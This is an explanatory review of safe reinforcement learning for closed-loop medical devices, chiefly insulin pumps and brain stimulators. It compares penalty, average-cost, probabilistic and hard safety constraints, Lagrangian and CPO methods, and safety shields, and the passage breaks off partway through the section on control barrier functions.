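# Safe reinforcement learning for medical devices: guarantees, patient-specific optimisation and their limits

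## What does it mean to let reinforcement learning run a medical device?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a decision rule by trial and feedback to collect as much reward as possible over time. It is best known for its successes in games and robotics, but for more than a decade researchers have also tried using it to decide, from minute to minute, how much therapy a medical device should deliver. These closed-loop devices measure the patient and adjust their own therapy in response. Examples include an insulin pump linked to a glucose sensor and a brain stimulator that follows the brain's electrical rhythms. *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems*, by Marks, Piper and colleagues, quotes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition of the class, which covers any device that uses feedback from a sensor to adjust the delivery or removal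 of energy or a substance, and so steers a physiological variable.

A medical device's controller is the software that turns sensor measurements into doses delivered by a pump or electrode. Engineers normally write its rules by hand or derive them from a model of the body. With reinforcement learning (RL), a computer finds the rules by trying actions, usually on a simulated patient, and keeping those that score well. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works concerns insulin pumps worn outside the body, and most of it comes from simulation. Any conclusion about implants or life-sustaining machines is an extrapolation unless a study tested such a device.

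### One turn of the loop

In type 1 diabetes the body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin from the pump causes hypoglycaemia, glucose below 70 mg/dL, which can cause seizures or death when severe. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Clinicians measure success by time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

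The loop begins with a sensor under the skin, which measures glucose in the fluid between cells every 3 to 5 minutes. Glucose there lags behind glucose in the blood, and the lag matters most when levels are changing fast (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). The controller uses the reading and the recent record to estimate the patient's glucose level, whether it is rising or falling, and how much insulin from earlier doses has yet to act. It then computes a dose. Commercial pumps commonly do this every 5 minutes, using a forecast 30 to 60 minutes ahead (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026, *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*).

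Insulin delivered under the skin works slowly. According to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. A controller that doses every five minutes therefore gives at least a dozen more doses before the first one reaches full strength.

### State, action, reward and policy

*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard vocabulary of RL to the insulin pump. The *state* is the patient's full condition at one moment, including glucose, insulin in the body, food and exercise. The *action* is the dose. After each action the body moves to a new state, and a formula called the *reward* scores the result. The *policy* is the learned rule that chooses the next action based on what the device observes. Training adjusts the policy until the average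 reward stops rising.

Huang and colleagues have the policy output a number $a$ between −1 and 1, which they convert to an infusion rate $I = I_{max}\,e^{\tau(a-1)}$, with $I_{max}$ = 5 units per minute and $\tau$ = 4. An output of −1 gives about 0.1 units per hour, 0 gives about 0.09 units per minute, and 1 gives the full 5 units per minute. This exponential scale allows fine control over background insulin as well as large mealtime doses. However, five minutes at the top rate would deliver 25 units, a dangerous dose for most adults who are not eating.

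Only the reward steers training away from that. Huang and colleagues start from a clinical risk index, $10\,[1.509\,((\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381)]^2$, where $g$ is glucose in mg/dL. The index is zero near 112 and rises faster below that than above it. It is about 14 at 210, which is 30 above the range, and about 36 at 40, which is 30 below. An earlier reward function that they build on rescales the index to lie between −1 and 0 and gives a flat reward of −15 whenever glucose falls to 40 or lower. Huang and colleagues found the penalty too small between 40 and 70 and smoothed it there.

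Even when the reward includes a penalty for severe hypoglycaemia, a policy that occasionally causes it can still get a higher total reward than one that avoids it. Much of the safety literature therefore takes harm out of the reward and sets a separate limit on it.

The device never has the patient's full state. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) explains that plasma insulin, the glucose arriving from the gut and the sugar released by the liver all stay hidden. Two people can both have a reading of 120 mg/dL when one ate an hour ago and has no insulin working, while the other has a large dose about to peak. They need opposite actions. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, but the controller receives only a noisy, delayed measurement of part of that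 state. The usual remedy is to give the policy a history of glucose readings and doses instead of a single reading. This reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because an unannounced meal can't be detected until glucose starts to rise.

### Frozen, learning and advisory systems

People say that RL "runs" a device in at least three different arrangements, and the safety problem changes with each.

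A *frozen policy* does not change once it is in the device. The developers train it beforehand, in a simulator or on recorded data, so testers can examine the exact policy that the patient will receive. Most RL research on brain stimulation uses frozen policies, because neural networks are too demanding to train on an implant. However, Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* that the training data go out of date as Parkinson's disease progresses and the brain's signals change.

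*Online adaptation* means that the policy or its settings keep changing during use, based on the patient's own data. After six months, the policy may therefore differ from the one testers approved. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) proposes a stimulator whose policy first trains on a brain model and then makes small adjustments inside the patient, with no further tuning by a neurologist. Gupta and colleagues use no prior training. Their algorithm tries 31 combinations of frequency and amplitude for about a second each, discards the weakest and settles on the best, but it has so far run only in a simulated brain.

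In *advisory* use, the software proposes and a person decides. *GUIDE* (2026) describes an RL system that suggests behavioural actions to someone with type 1 diabetes but does not control the insulin pump. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report on another that advised 15 adults on insulin doses around high-fat meals and exercise. A clinician can likewise review a proposed setting before programming it. Bad advice can still do harm, but only if a person accepts it. Good results with advice are therefore weak evidence of how the same software would perform acting alone overnight.

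The word "adaptive" is also confusing because it has more than one meaning. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* describes how CamAPS FX, a commercial insulin system, starts from body weight and total daily insulin, then keeps revising its estimates of the user's insulin sensitivity and of how long insulin stays active. This is online adaptation without RL. In adaptive brain stimulation, the word usually means only that a fixed rule adjusts the current in response to a brain signal.

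### What devices in use do without RL

Most commercial insulin systems use model predictive control (MPC). The controller simulates the patient with a mathematical model to compare possible dosing plans, gives the first dose of the best plan, and repeats the process at the next reading. Galeano and colleagues list CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ as MPC systems. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which sets the dose from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. Designers commonly add fixed safety rules, such as limits on delivery.

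Looking ahead seems to help a controller. In a randomised crossover study cited by Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, personalised MPC kept people in range 74.4% of the time, against 63.7% for PID, with no significant difference in time below 70 mg/dL. Yet the PID-based MiniMed 780G ranked first for time in range in a network meta-analysis of commercial systems. Galeano and colleagues warn that this ranking rests on indirect comparisons between dissimilar trials. Together, the two results suggest that a pump's performance depends on more than the type of algorithm. RL has strong competition from automated delivery, which raised time in range by 11.74% across 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants.

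Brain stimulators use even simpler rules. Conventional deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease sends constant pulses through implanted electrodes, whatever the patient is doing. Helen Bronte-Stewart, the Stanford neurologist who led development of the adaptive version with Medtronic, compares this to taking two blood-pressure drugs without ever measuring the pressure (interview in Hannon, 2026, *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's*). The adaptive version tracks the strength of slow brain rhythms, mostly in the beta band (about 13 to 30 cycles per second), which tend to get stronger as symptoms worsen.

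*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes the two rules that Medtronic's device uses to adjust stimulation. With a single threshold, stimulation moves to its upper limit within 250 milliseconds when the signal exceeds the threshold and back to its lower limit when the signal drops. With two thresholds, stimulation changes over minutes, rising when the signal is above the upper threshold, falling when it is below the lower one and holding steady in between. Clinicians set the limits for each patient. Earlier studies let stimulation fall to zero instead of stopping at a lower limit, and in at least one of them symptoms came back.

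The pivotal trial of these rules, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people in the US, Canada and Europe who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Eleven of them had no usable brain signal. Those who tolerated both modes spent 30 days in each, in random order and without knowing which was on, and could then continue for ten months. The main measure was "on-time", the hours when symptoms are well controlled without troublesome involuntary movements. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91% of participants met the goal with two thresholds and 79% with one; the trial required 50%. The single-threshold mode used 15% less electrical energy than continuous stimulation, a much smaller reduction than the roughly 48 to 74% that Stanslaski and colleagues cite from short studies. All but one of the stimulation-related adverse events resolved during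 set-up and adjustment.

The trial aimed only to show that on-time would not fall by much compared with continuous stimulation. The percentages are based on a cut-off of two hours a day that the investigators chose afterwards. Only exploratory analyses suggested a gain. The trial is therefore good evidence that people can live with a threshold rule at home for months, but weak evidence that the rule works better than constant stimulation. Medtronic (2025) announced that the FDA had approved the system in February 2025, and Newronika (2026) has since obtained European certification for a rival system. Gupta and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no commercial stimulator used RL.

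### What RL might add

The first attraction of RL is that it can plan over a long horizon. PID reacts only after glucose has changed, and MPC can plan only as far ahead as its model is reliable. An RL policy is trained on the sum of rewards over many hours, so training penalises a dinner dose that causes a low at two in the morning, even if no one has written an equation linking the two.

RL could also spare people from entering the carbohydrate in each meal, which nearly all current insulin systems still require. Huang and colleagues describe an RL controller by Fox and colleagues that worked without meal entries. On 30 simulated patients, it cut median glucose risk by nearly 50% and time in hypoglycaemia by 99.8% compared with non-RL methods. The experiments covered more than 2.1 million simulated hours, or about 240 years, which no patient could supply. Conventional controllers can also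 work without meal entries. In a crossover study reported by Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, they kept 35 adults' glucose in range more than 70% of the time.

Individual tuning may be the better argument for using reinforcement learning in implants. A patient with a conventional stimulator sees a neurologist several times a year to have the settings adjusted, and an adaptive stimulator also needs thresholds and limits set. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* followed eight patients on Medtronic's two-threshold mode. Six chose to stay on it, but the clinicians struggled to select the signal and the thresholds, and electrical artefacts sometimes changed the stimulation in the wrong direction. A learning algorithm could search the settings faster than a clinic can, but it would rely on the same contaminated signal.

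### Why errors are dangerous

Because insulin takes time to act, dosing mistakes can accumulate before their effects show. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* gives an everyday example. Someone eats and forgets the mealtime dose, and the pump detects the rise in glucose and automatically increases insulin. The person then remembers and takes the full dose as well. The dose calculator may not count the automatic insulin, and glucose drops too low an hour or two later. A learned policy can make the same error if its record of past doses is too short or its estimate of how long insulin lasts in that patient is wrong.

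*In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) calls an insulin-only artificial pancreas underactuated because it can lower glucose but cannot raise it. If glucose falls too low during sleep, the pump cannot correct it and the patient cannot eat. Commercial algorithms are cautious for this reason. Pumps that also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, ease the problem but make the device more complicated.

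Implants also have limited computing power and battery capacity. Marks and colleagues advise keeping any calculation on the device compact. Sending data to an outside computer slows the response and depends on a wireless link. Gupta and colleagues tested algorithms on small commercial chips. Their lightweight algorithm took under two minutes to settle, but afterwards it still drew 82 milliwatts at the slowest clock speed, compared with 2.5 for the Summit RC+S, an implantable research stimulator. They could not train a neural-network policy on the chips. Custom chips and less frequent sampling might reduce the power gap. The limits on computing power and battery also apply to any safety check that has to run alongside the policy.

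With conventional stimulation, a clinician hears the patient's complaints and changes the settings. A closed-loop device adjusts stimulation between visits, when no clinician is watching, and Marks and colleagues note that it can become unstable while correcting a deviation. They want every such device to have a fallback mode and explicit conditions for entering and leaving automatic control.

### How fast each device can do harm

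How much these problems matter depends on the organ. In the comparison below, the entries for heart and lung devices are based on general physiology, not on studies of learned controllers.

| Device | What a wrong action does | Time to serious harm | What can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia; too little can lead to ketoacidosis | Hours; severe hypoglycaemia can kill within 6 hours, according to Huang and colleagues | Food, glucose or glucagon for a low; more insulin for a high |
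| Brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease | Tremor and stiffness return, or speech slurs and involuntary movements appear | Seconds to minutes for symptoms; grave injury mostly through falls | Going back to the earlier setting, in most cases |
| Pacemaker | A patient who depends on pacing loses the heartbeat | Fainting within seconds, death within minutes | Prompt pacing |
| Defibrillator | A missed shock leaves a lethal rhythm running; a needless one hurts and can set off a dangerous rhythm | Seconds to minutes | A later shock, if it comes in time |
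| Ventilator | Too little air starves the brain of oxygen; too much pressure injures the lungs | Minutes without oxygen; minutes to days for lung injury | Ventilation by hand; injured lungs heal slowly |
| Heart pump | Too slow, and organs lose blood flow; too fast, and the pump sucks the heart chamber empty | Seconds to minutes if the heart cannot cope alone | A change of speed, though not after a stroke |

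Most of the evidence comes from insulin pumps, which are unrepresentative of the other devices. A pump's errors take hours to become lethal, and the next glucose reading is never more than a few minutes away, so a second piece of software has time to notice a bad trend and cut the dose. A defibrillator leaves only seconds to intervene, so the success of a safety method in pumps is little evidence that it would work there if it depends on having more time. A pump's controller must also account for insulin it delivered an hour ago, whereas a pacemaker's effect shows on the next heartbeat. A brain stimulator may be allowed to try out settings because the effect of a poor one wears off, but the same approach would be reckless in a pump, which cannot withdraw insulin it has already delivered.

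## What would count as a safety guarantee?

Engineers use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. Saying that an insulin pump keeps hypoglycaemia rare could mean that training discouraged low glucose, or that the average simulated patient seldom had it. It could also mean that 99 patients in 100 had no low glucose overnight, or that no patient within stated bounds can have it. To compare these claims, readers need to know which harm each one limits, in which patients, for how long, and under what assumptions about the body.

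In *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Bouvier (2024) sorts the methods by whether their constraints are soft, probabilistic or hard. The soft group is worth splitting into penalties and limits on average cost, because the two fail in different ways.

### A penalty in the reward

The weakest arrangement subtracts a charge for harm from the reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t - w\,c_t)\Big]$$

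Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $c_t$ is a safety cost, for example 1 when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. The designer fixes the weight $w$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just under 1, makes later events count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training patients and chance. The formula sets no limits, so it provides no safety guarantee for any patient over any length of time.

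In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on simulated mealtime insulin dosing. The reward penalised hypoglycaemia, yet over 200 trials the standard algorithm often proposed treatment that made it more common than before.

Raising the weight doesn't reliably fix this. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports that, with a simulated four-legged robot, a weight of 1 produced policies with very high safety costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned the task. Sometimes no weight gives the correct answer. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ under a limit. The correct $x$ lies between those endpoints, but any weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$,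 which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, where $\cos x$ is largest.

The same thing happens in RL proper. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend a third of its time in each of two places. If one place has the larger weight, the agent ignores the other. With equal weights, it can still neglect one. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) concludes that hard clinical exclusions should never exist only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them off against other rewards.

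### A limit on the average cost

The standard way to give harm its own limit is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use it for diabetes. Its ingredients are the states $S$, the actions $A$, the probabilities $P$ of moving from one state to the next, the reward $R$, the safety cost $C$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the cost limit $d$. The task is

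$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The limit $d$ rules out any policy whose cost exceeds it, however well the policy otherwise controls glucose. But the limit applies to the average cost over the starting states, patients and chance events of the training environment, so the cost for an individual patient can still exceed $d$.

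Discounting also shortens the period that the limit covers. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and a dose every five minutes, a low a day from now counts about 6% as much as one now, so the limit mostly concerns the next eight hours or so. Developers can avoid this by setting $\gamma$ to 1 and fixing the length of the episode.

### A limit on the probability of harm

The next step up limits how often patients leave the safe set, the states regarded as acceptable. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

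$$\Pr\big(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } t = 0,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

One excursion counts as a failure, whether it lasts five minutes or five hours. For an implant that stays in the body for ten years, a value of $\delta$ means very little without the horizon $T$. A policy with a 1% chance of leaving the safe set on any given day has a 97% chance of leaving it at least once in a year, if the days are independent.

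This kind of limit is hard to optimise directly, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation uses the fact that the probability of ever being unsafe can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A CMDP with a tight enough limit on expected unsafe steps therefore meets the probability limit too, but it can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose the probability limit allows a low on one day in 20, and a typical low lasts an hour, or 12 readings. That works out to an average of 0.6 low readings a day, but the approximation would allow only 0.05, which is 12 times stricter than intended.

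Thomas and colleagues limit a different probability, one that concerns the learning process:

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the recorded data, $a$ the learning algorithm, and $g$ the increase in average hypoglycaemia compared with the patient's current treatment. With $\delta$ = 5%, at most one data set in 20 would lead the algorithm to return a worse policy. When the data are insufficient, it keeps the current policy. In the insulin simulation, this algorithm never returned a policy that increased hypoglycaemia, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. The guarantee covers the decision to change treatment but not any particular night, because $g$ is an average over days.

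### A proof that the safe set is never left

The strongest guarantee has no average and no time limit:

$$s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0,\; \text{all } s_0 \in S_0,\; \text{all disturbances in } W$$

$S_0$ is the set of permitted starting states. $W$ is the range of meals, exercise, sensor errors and bodily differences that the proof allows for. The guarantee does not cover a patient who falls outside $W$ or whose body departs from the equations in the proof. Bouvier points out that several methods at this level need an accurate model of the system, which RL usually lacks. Others train a neural network to certify safety, but an engineer would have to check the network at every possible state to be sure of the certificate.

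An insulin pump can't raise glucose, so a proof that one is safe would have to exclude cases such as a long run after a large dinner dose, assume that the person eats, or use a wider safe set. Runtime checks known as shields are meant to provide this level of assurance, but they have the same problem.

### The Lagrangian method

Most safe RL software works with the CMDP. The commonest way to solve it is to go back to a penalty and let the weight change during training. The Lagrangian is

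$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the average total reward, $J_C$ the average total cost and $\lambda$ the multiplier. Training alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy for the present $\lambda$, using ordinary RL. It then runs the policy, measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

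Suppose the limit is 4% of time below 70 mg/dL, the policy spends 7% there, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5. The multiplier rises by 1.5, and it rises again after every round that ends above 4%. Once the policy gets down to 2%, the multiplier falls by 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of violation.

The Lagrange multiplier tends to overshoot. The textbook compares its update to the integral term of a PID controller. By the time the cost falls to the limit, the multiplier is too high, so the policy becomes over-cautious and then swings back. Adding proportional and derivative terms reduces the swings. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as widely recognised, and as worse when the multiplier varies from state to state.

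The method has good theory behind it, but the theory guarantees less than a device needs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that, with the ideal multiplier, the penalised problem has the same best value as the constrained one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that this isn't enough, because several policies can tie for that best value and some of them break the limit. They prove that the agent's long-run average meets the limit if the multiplier keeps updating while the agent acts and some policy can meet the limit with room to spare. This doesn't guarantee that the current policy is safe if the updates stop at an arbitrary point.

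A frozen policy is the policy left when updates stop. Continuing to update the multiplier inside the device would be a form of online adaptation, and the theorem would still hold only in the long run, so good months could offset a bad one.

With neural networks, even the average cost may exceed the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, evaluated trained policies on a simulated task in which a robot steers around hazards, with a cost limit of 25. The two Lagrangian methods that did the task well had average costs of 47 and 48.

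### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. In each round the algorithm runs the current policy and estimates how the reward and the cost would change if it adjusted the policy's parameters $\theta$ slightly. It then solves

$$\max_\theta \; g^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \rho$$

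The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of the reward and the cost. The current cost exceeds its limit $d$ by $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$, which is negative when the cost is below the limit. The first constraint approximates the cost as a straight line. The second keeps the change in behaviour, measured by $H$, small enough for that approximation to be reasonably accurate.

If the policy's current cost is 3.5% and the limit is 4%, the algorithm can accept a step expected to add 0.3 percentage points, but not one expected to add 0.8. After choosing a step, it shrinks it until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If no permitted step would bring the cost under the limit, the algorithm ignores the reward for that round and takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering the cost.

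Achiam and colleagues prove a worst case for the exact version of this update:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\rho}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference, over all states, that the new policy's next action makes to the expected future cost. The extra term can be enormous. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\rho$ = 0.01 it is 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If the cost at each step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound becomes uninformative once $\epsilon$ passes about 0.07. And the software that people actually run uses the straight-line version with sampled estimates, which the proof doesn't cover.

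In the original experiments, CPO kept simulated robots close to the limit, while a Lagrangian-type method overshot during training. Tetteh and Fleming's results on their hazard task were less encouraging. The average cost was 19, within the limit of 25, but the policies earned little reward and the worst tenth of episodes averaged a cost of 139. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO or the common Lagrangian methods, either during training or after convergence, which seems a fair assessment of the software but a harsh one of the theory.

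A method can break the limit during training in a simulator without harming anyone, because only the final frozen policy has to comply. Under online adaptation, every intermediate policy treats a real patient. For this harder case, Mestres and colleagues show that if the starting policy is safe, the cost stays within a calculable margin of the limit through $K$ updates, with a probability that falls as $K$ grows. Designers can tighten the limit by that margin in advance.

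However, the data requirement is severe. The formula requires about 20 million runs per update for a policy with 5,000 parameters, 1,000 updates, a 5% overall chance of failure, a sampling tolerance of 0.1 and gradient estimates no larger than 1. Only a simulator could supply that many runs. Mestres and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot experiments didn't satisfy all the theorem's assumptions.

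These results hold only for the environment that produced the data. Kwon and colleagues stress that the guarantees depend on the training distribution, and found that policies often broke their limits on unseen patients.

### One hundred patients and a 4% limit

Suppose a policy must keep patients' average time below 70 mg/dL to at most 4%. Of the 100 patients it treats, 95 spend 1% of their time below 70 (about 14 minutes a day) and five spend 60% (more than 14 hours a day). The average is (95 × 1 + 5 × 60) / 100 = 3.95%, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though five patients are in grave danger.

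*SteinGate* (2026) gives the general reason: under a limit on expected cost, many safe runs can offset a few catastrophic ones. Training also doesn't prioritise the five patients, because cutting the other 95 patients' time from 1% to 0.9% improves the average as much as cutting the five patients' time from 60% to 58.1%.

One alternative is to apply the limit to each patient, so that $\mathbb{E}[C_i] \le 4\%$ for every patient $i$, where $C_i$ is that patient's share of time below 70. Another is to limit the tail with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst-off fraction $\alpha$:

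$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the level that a share $u$ of patients stay at or below. For the worst tenth of 100 patients, the formula gives the average of the ten highest values, which is (5 × 60 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 30.5%.

| Where the 4% limit applies | Value in the example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all patients | 3.95% | Met |
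| At least 95% of patients | Exactly 95% are under 4% | Met |
| Average over the worst-off 10% | 30.5% | Broken |
| Every patient | 60% for the worst-off | Broken for five patients |

The second row shows that a limit on probability can miss the problem, as the average can. It counts the five patients but ignores how badly they are doing. CVaR does account for severity, but it doesn't guarantee that each patient stays within the limit. If the five came down to 7%, the worst tenth would average exactly 4% and the policy would pass, though those five would still be well over the limit.

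Most patients would probably want the per-patient limit, but it has gaps too. An average of 1% could mean 14 minutes every day or one 100-minute low a week. This limit is also the hardest to establish in advance, because it requires knowing how a particular person will respond.

Tail limits need large numbers of patients. In the simulated study by Fox and colleagues, which had 30 patients, the worst 5% would be one or two people. Even if none of 30 randomly chosen patients fails, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the usual estimators for such limits, including CVaR, break down when violations are rare, as they should be with a safe device.

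Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. In the worst tenth of episodes, every policy exceeded the safety limit, with safety costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. They then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on the tasks with many hazards, but the reward collapsed and the worst tenth of episodes still exceeded the limit.

Simulated walking and running robots were easier, and on the two tasks with the worst tails, several methods controlled the tails without losing the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the tail when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. If that carries over to patients, which nobody has shown, a tail limit would most help patients whose glucose can be controlled well without lows. For someone whose glucose swings unpredictably, the limit might only produce a pump that gives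 too little insulin.

### Choosing the cost and the limit

All these formulas take the cost function and the limit as given. Time below 70 mg/dL is a sensible but rough cost, since an hour at 68 counts the same as an hour at 40. A simulator can compute it from true blood glucose, whereas a device in use has only sensor readings, which lag behind blood glucose.

More elaborate cost functions bring other problems. Kwon and colleagues base theirs on glucose predicted two hours ahead, weight lows more heavily than highs, and add penalties for exceeding daily caps and for intervening too often. Frequent interventions are mainly a burden on the patient, but because they count towards the same total as lows, fewer interventions could offset more lows. Choosing a cost function for brain stimulators would probably be harder still, because a limit based on the recorded brain signal could miss slurred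 speech or a fall.

How a treatment is judged also depends on who pays for it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained simulated insulin policies to minimise medical risk and then scored them on the patient's expected bill. Larger neural networks lowered the risk of hypoglycaemia further but used more insulin. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues count the reward as misspecified for a patient who can't easily afford insulin, though many doctors would consider the policy a success.

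*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) contains two descriptions of the same glucose task that differ in this way. One puts avoiding dangerous highs and lows first and prefers less insulin only as a tie-break. The other minimises total expense and treats avoiding one instance of low glucose as equivalent to saving about 0.4 units of insulin, or 13 cents at Pan and colleagues' price. Few patients would infer that trade-off from the phrase "lowest possible total cost".

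Someone also has to choose the safety limit. International consensus targets allow most adults to spend up to 4% of their time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, but older and high-risk people under 1%, so setting one limit for all pump users would be a clinical decision. Thomas and colleagues' framework lets the person applying it define harm, and that person might be a doctor with no training in statistics. Zhao wants developers to document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken.

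Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit can at least be "checked, reported, and contested", even if a constraint only moves the value judgement from the penalty weight to the limit. The finished policy either meets the limit or does not, and anyone who relaxes the limit has to change the stated requirement. Lowering a penalty weight from 5 to 4 can have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

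The example of the 100 patients partly supports them. The 4% rule hid five people, but because it was explicit, a reviewer could ask which patients were averaged and demand the figure for the worst tenth. Reviewers can do this only if the developer publishes the definition of the cost, the patients included and the time span along with the number. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that a policy can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, so the figure most worth challenging is the one for patients who were not in the training data.

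## Can a safety filter make a learned policy safe?

A safety filter, or shield, checks each dose just before the device delivers it, then allows, reduces or replaces it. The limits in a CMDP instead act on the policy during training. Because the shield doesn't depend on how the policy works, the same one can guard a frozen policy or one that is still learning on the patient. It needs a way to identify dangerous doses, which for insulin means predicting a dose's effects over several hours.

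*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of shield. A post-shield replaces the policy's chosen action if it is unsafe, for example by cutting a 4-unit dose to 1 unit. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, such as doses of up to 1 unit. Neither shield changes the behaviour of a policy that never proposes an unsafe dose.

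### Shields computed from a known model

The strictest shields are built from a model that lists every state the patient can be in and every possible result of each action. The developer marks the unsafe states. An algorithm then marks any other state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. This method assumes the body always responds in the worst possible way, like an opponent in a game, and game theorists call the remaining states the winning region. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the patient in that region.

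The backward search catches dangers that a simple glucose cut-off misses. A reading of 110 mg/dL looks harmless, but if five units of insulin have yet to act and no food is on the way, the pump can't prevent low blood sugar. The search would put that state on the danger list, so the filter would block the earlier dose that leads to it.

But if the shield must guard against a patient who may skip any meal and go for a run at any moment, few doses are safe, and perhaps none. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no shield exists when no action is safe, and that the practical answer is to lower the safety requirement.

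A safety filter can be made less restrictive by tolerating some risk. A probabilistic shield, one such filter, permits an action if safe choices afterwards could keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps within a limit. The total risk over a run can still exceed that limit. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the limit is 10% over four steps, and a risky action carries a 10% chance of disaster each time. The shield permits the action at every step, because the policy could always play safe from then on. A policy that takes the risk all four times has a 34% chance of disaster.

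Model size is another obstacle. The best current methods handle models with billions of states, but the standard insulin simulator tracks 13 quantities, and dividing each into only ten levels gives ten trillion states. The device also can't observe most of those quantities, which makes the computation much harder. Developers can drop features that don't affect safety and approximate the set of safe actions cautiously. The guarantee still always depends on the model, so if the model leaves out exercise, the shield doesn't protect against low blood sugar caused by exercise.

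### Control barrier functions

Control engineers avoid listing states by using a formula. They choose a function $h(x)$ of the patient's state $x$ that is zero or more exactly when the patient is safe. For low glucose, $h$ could be glucose minus 70. The function is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available dose $u$ satisfies

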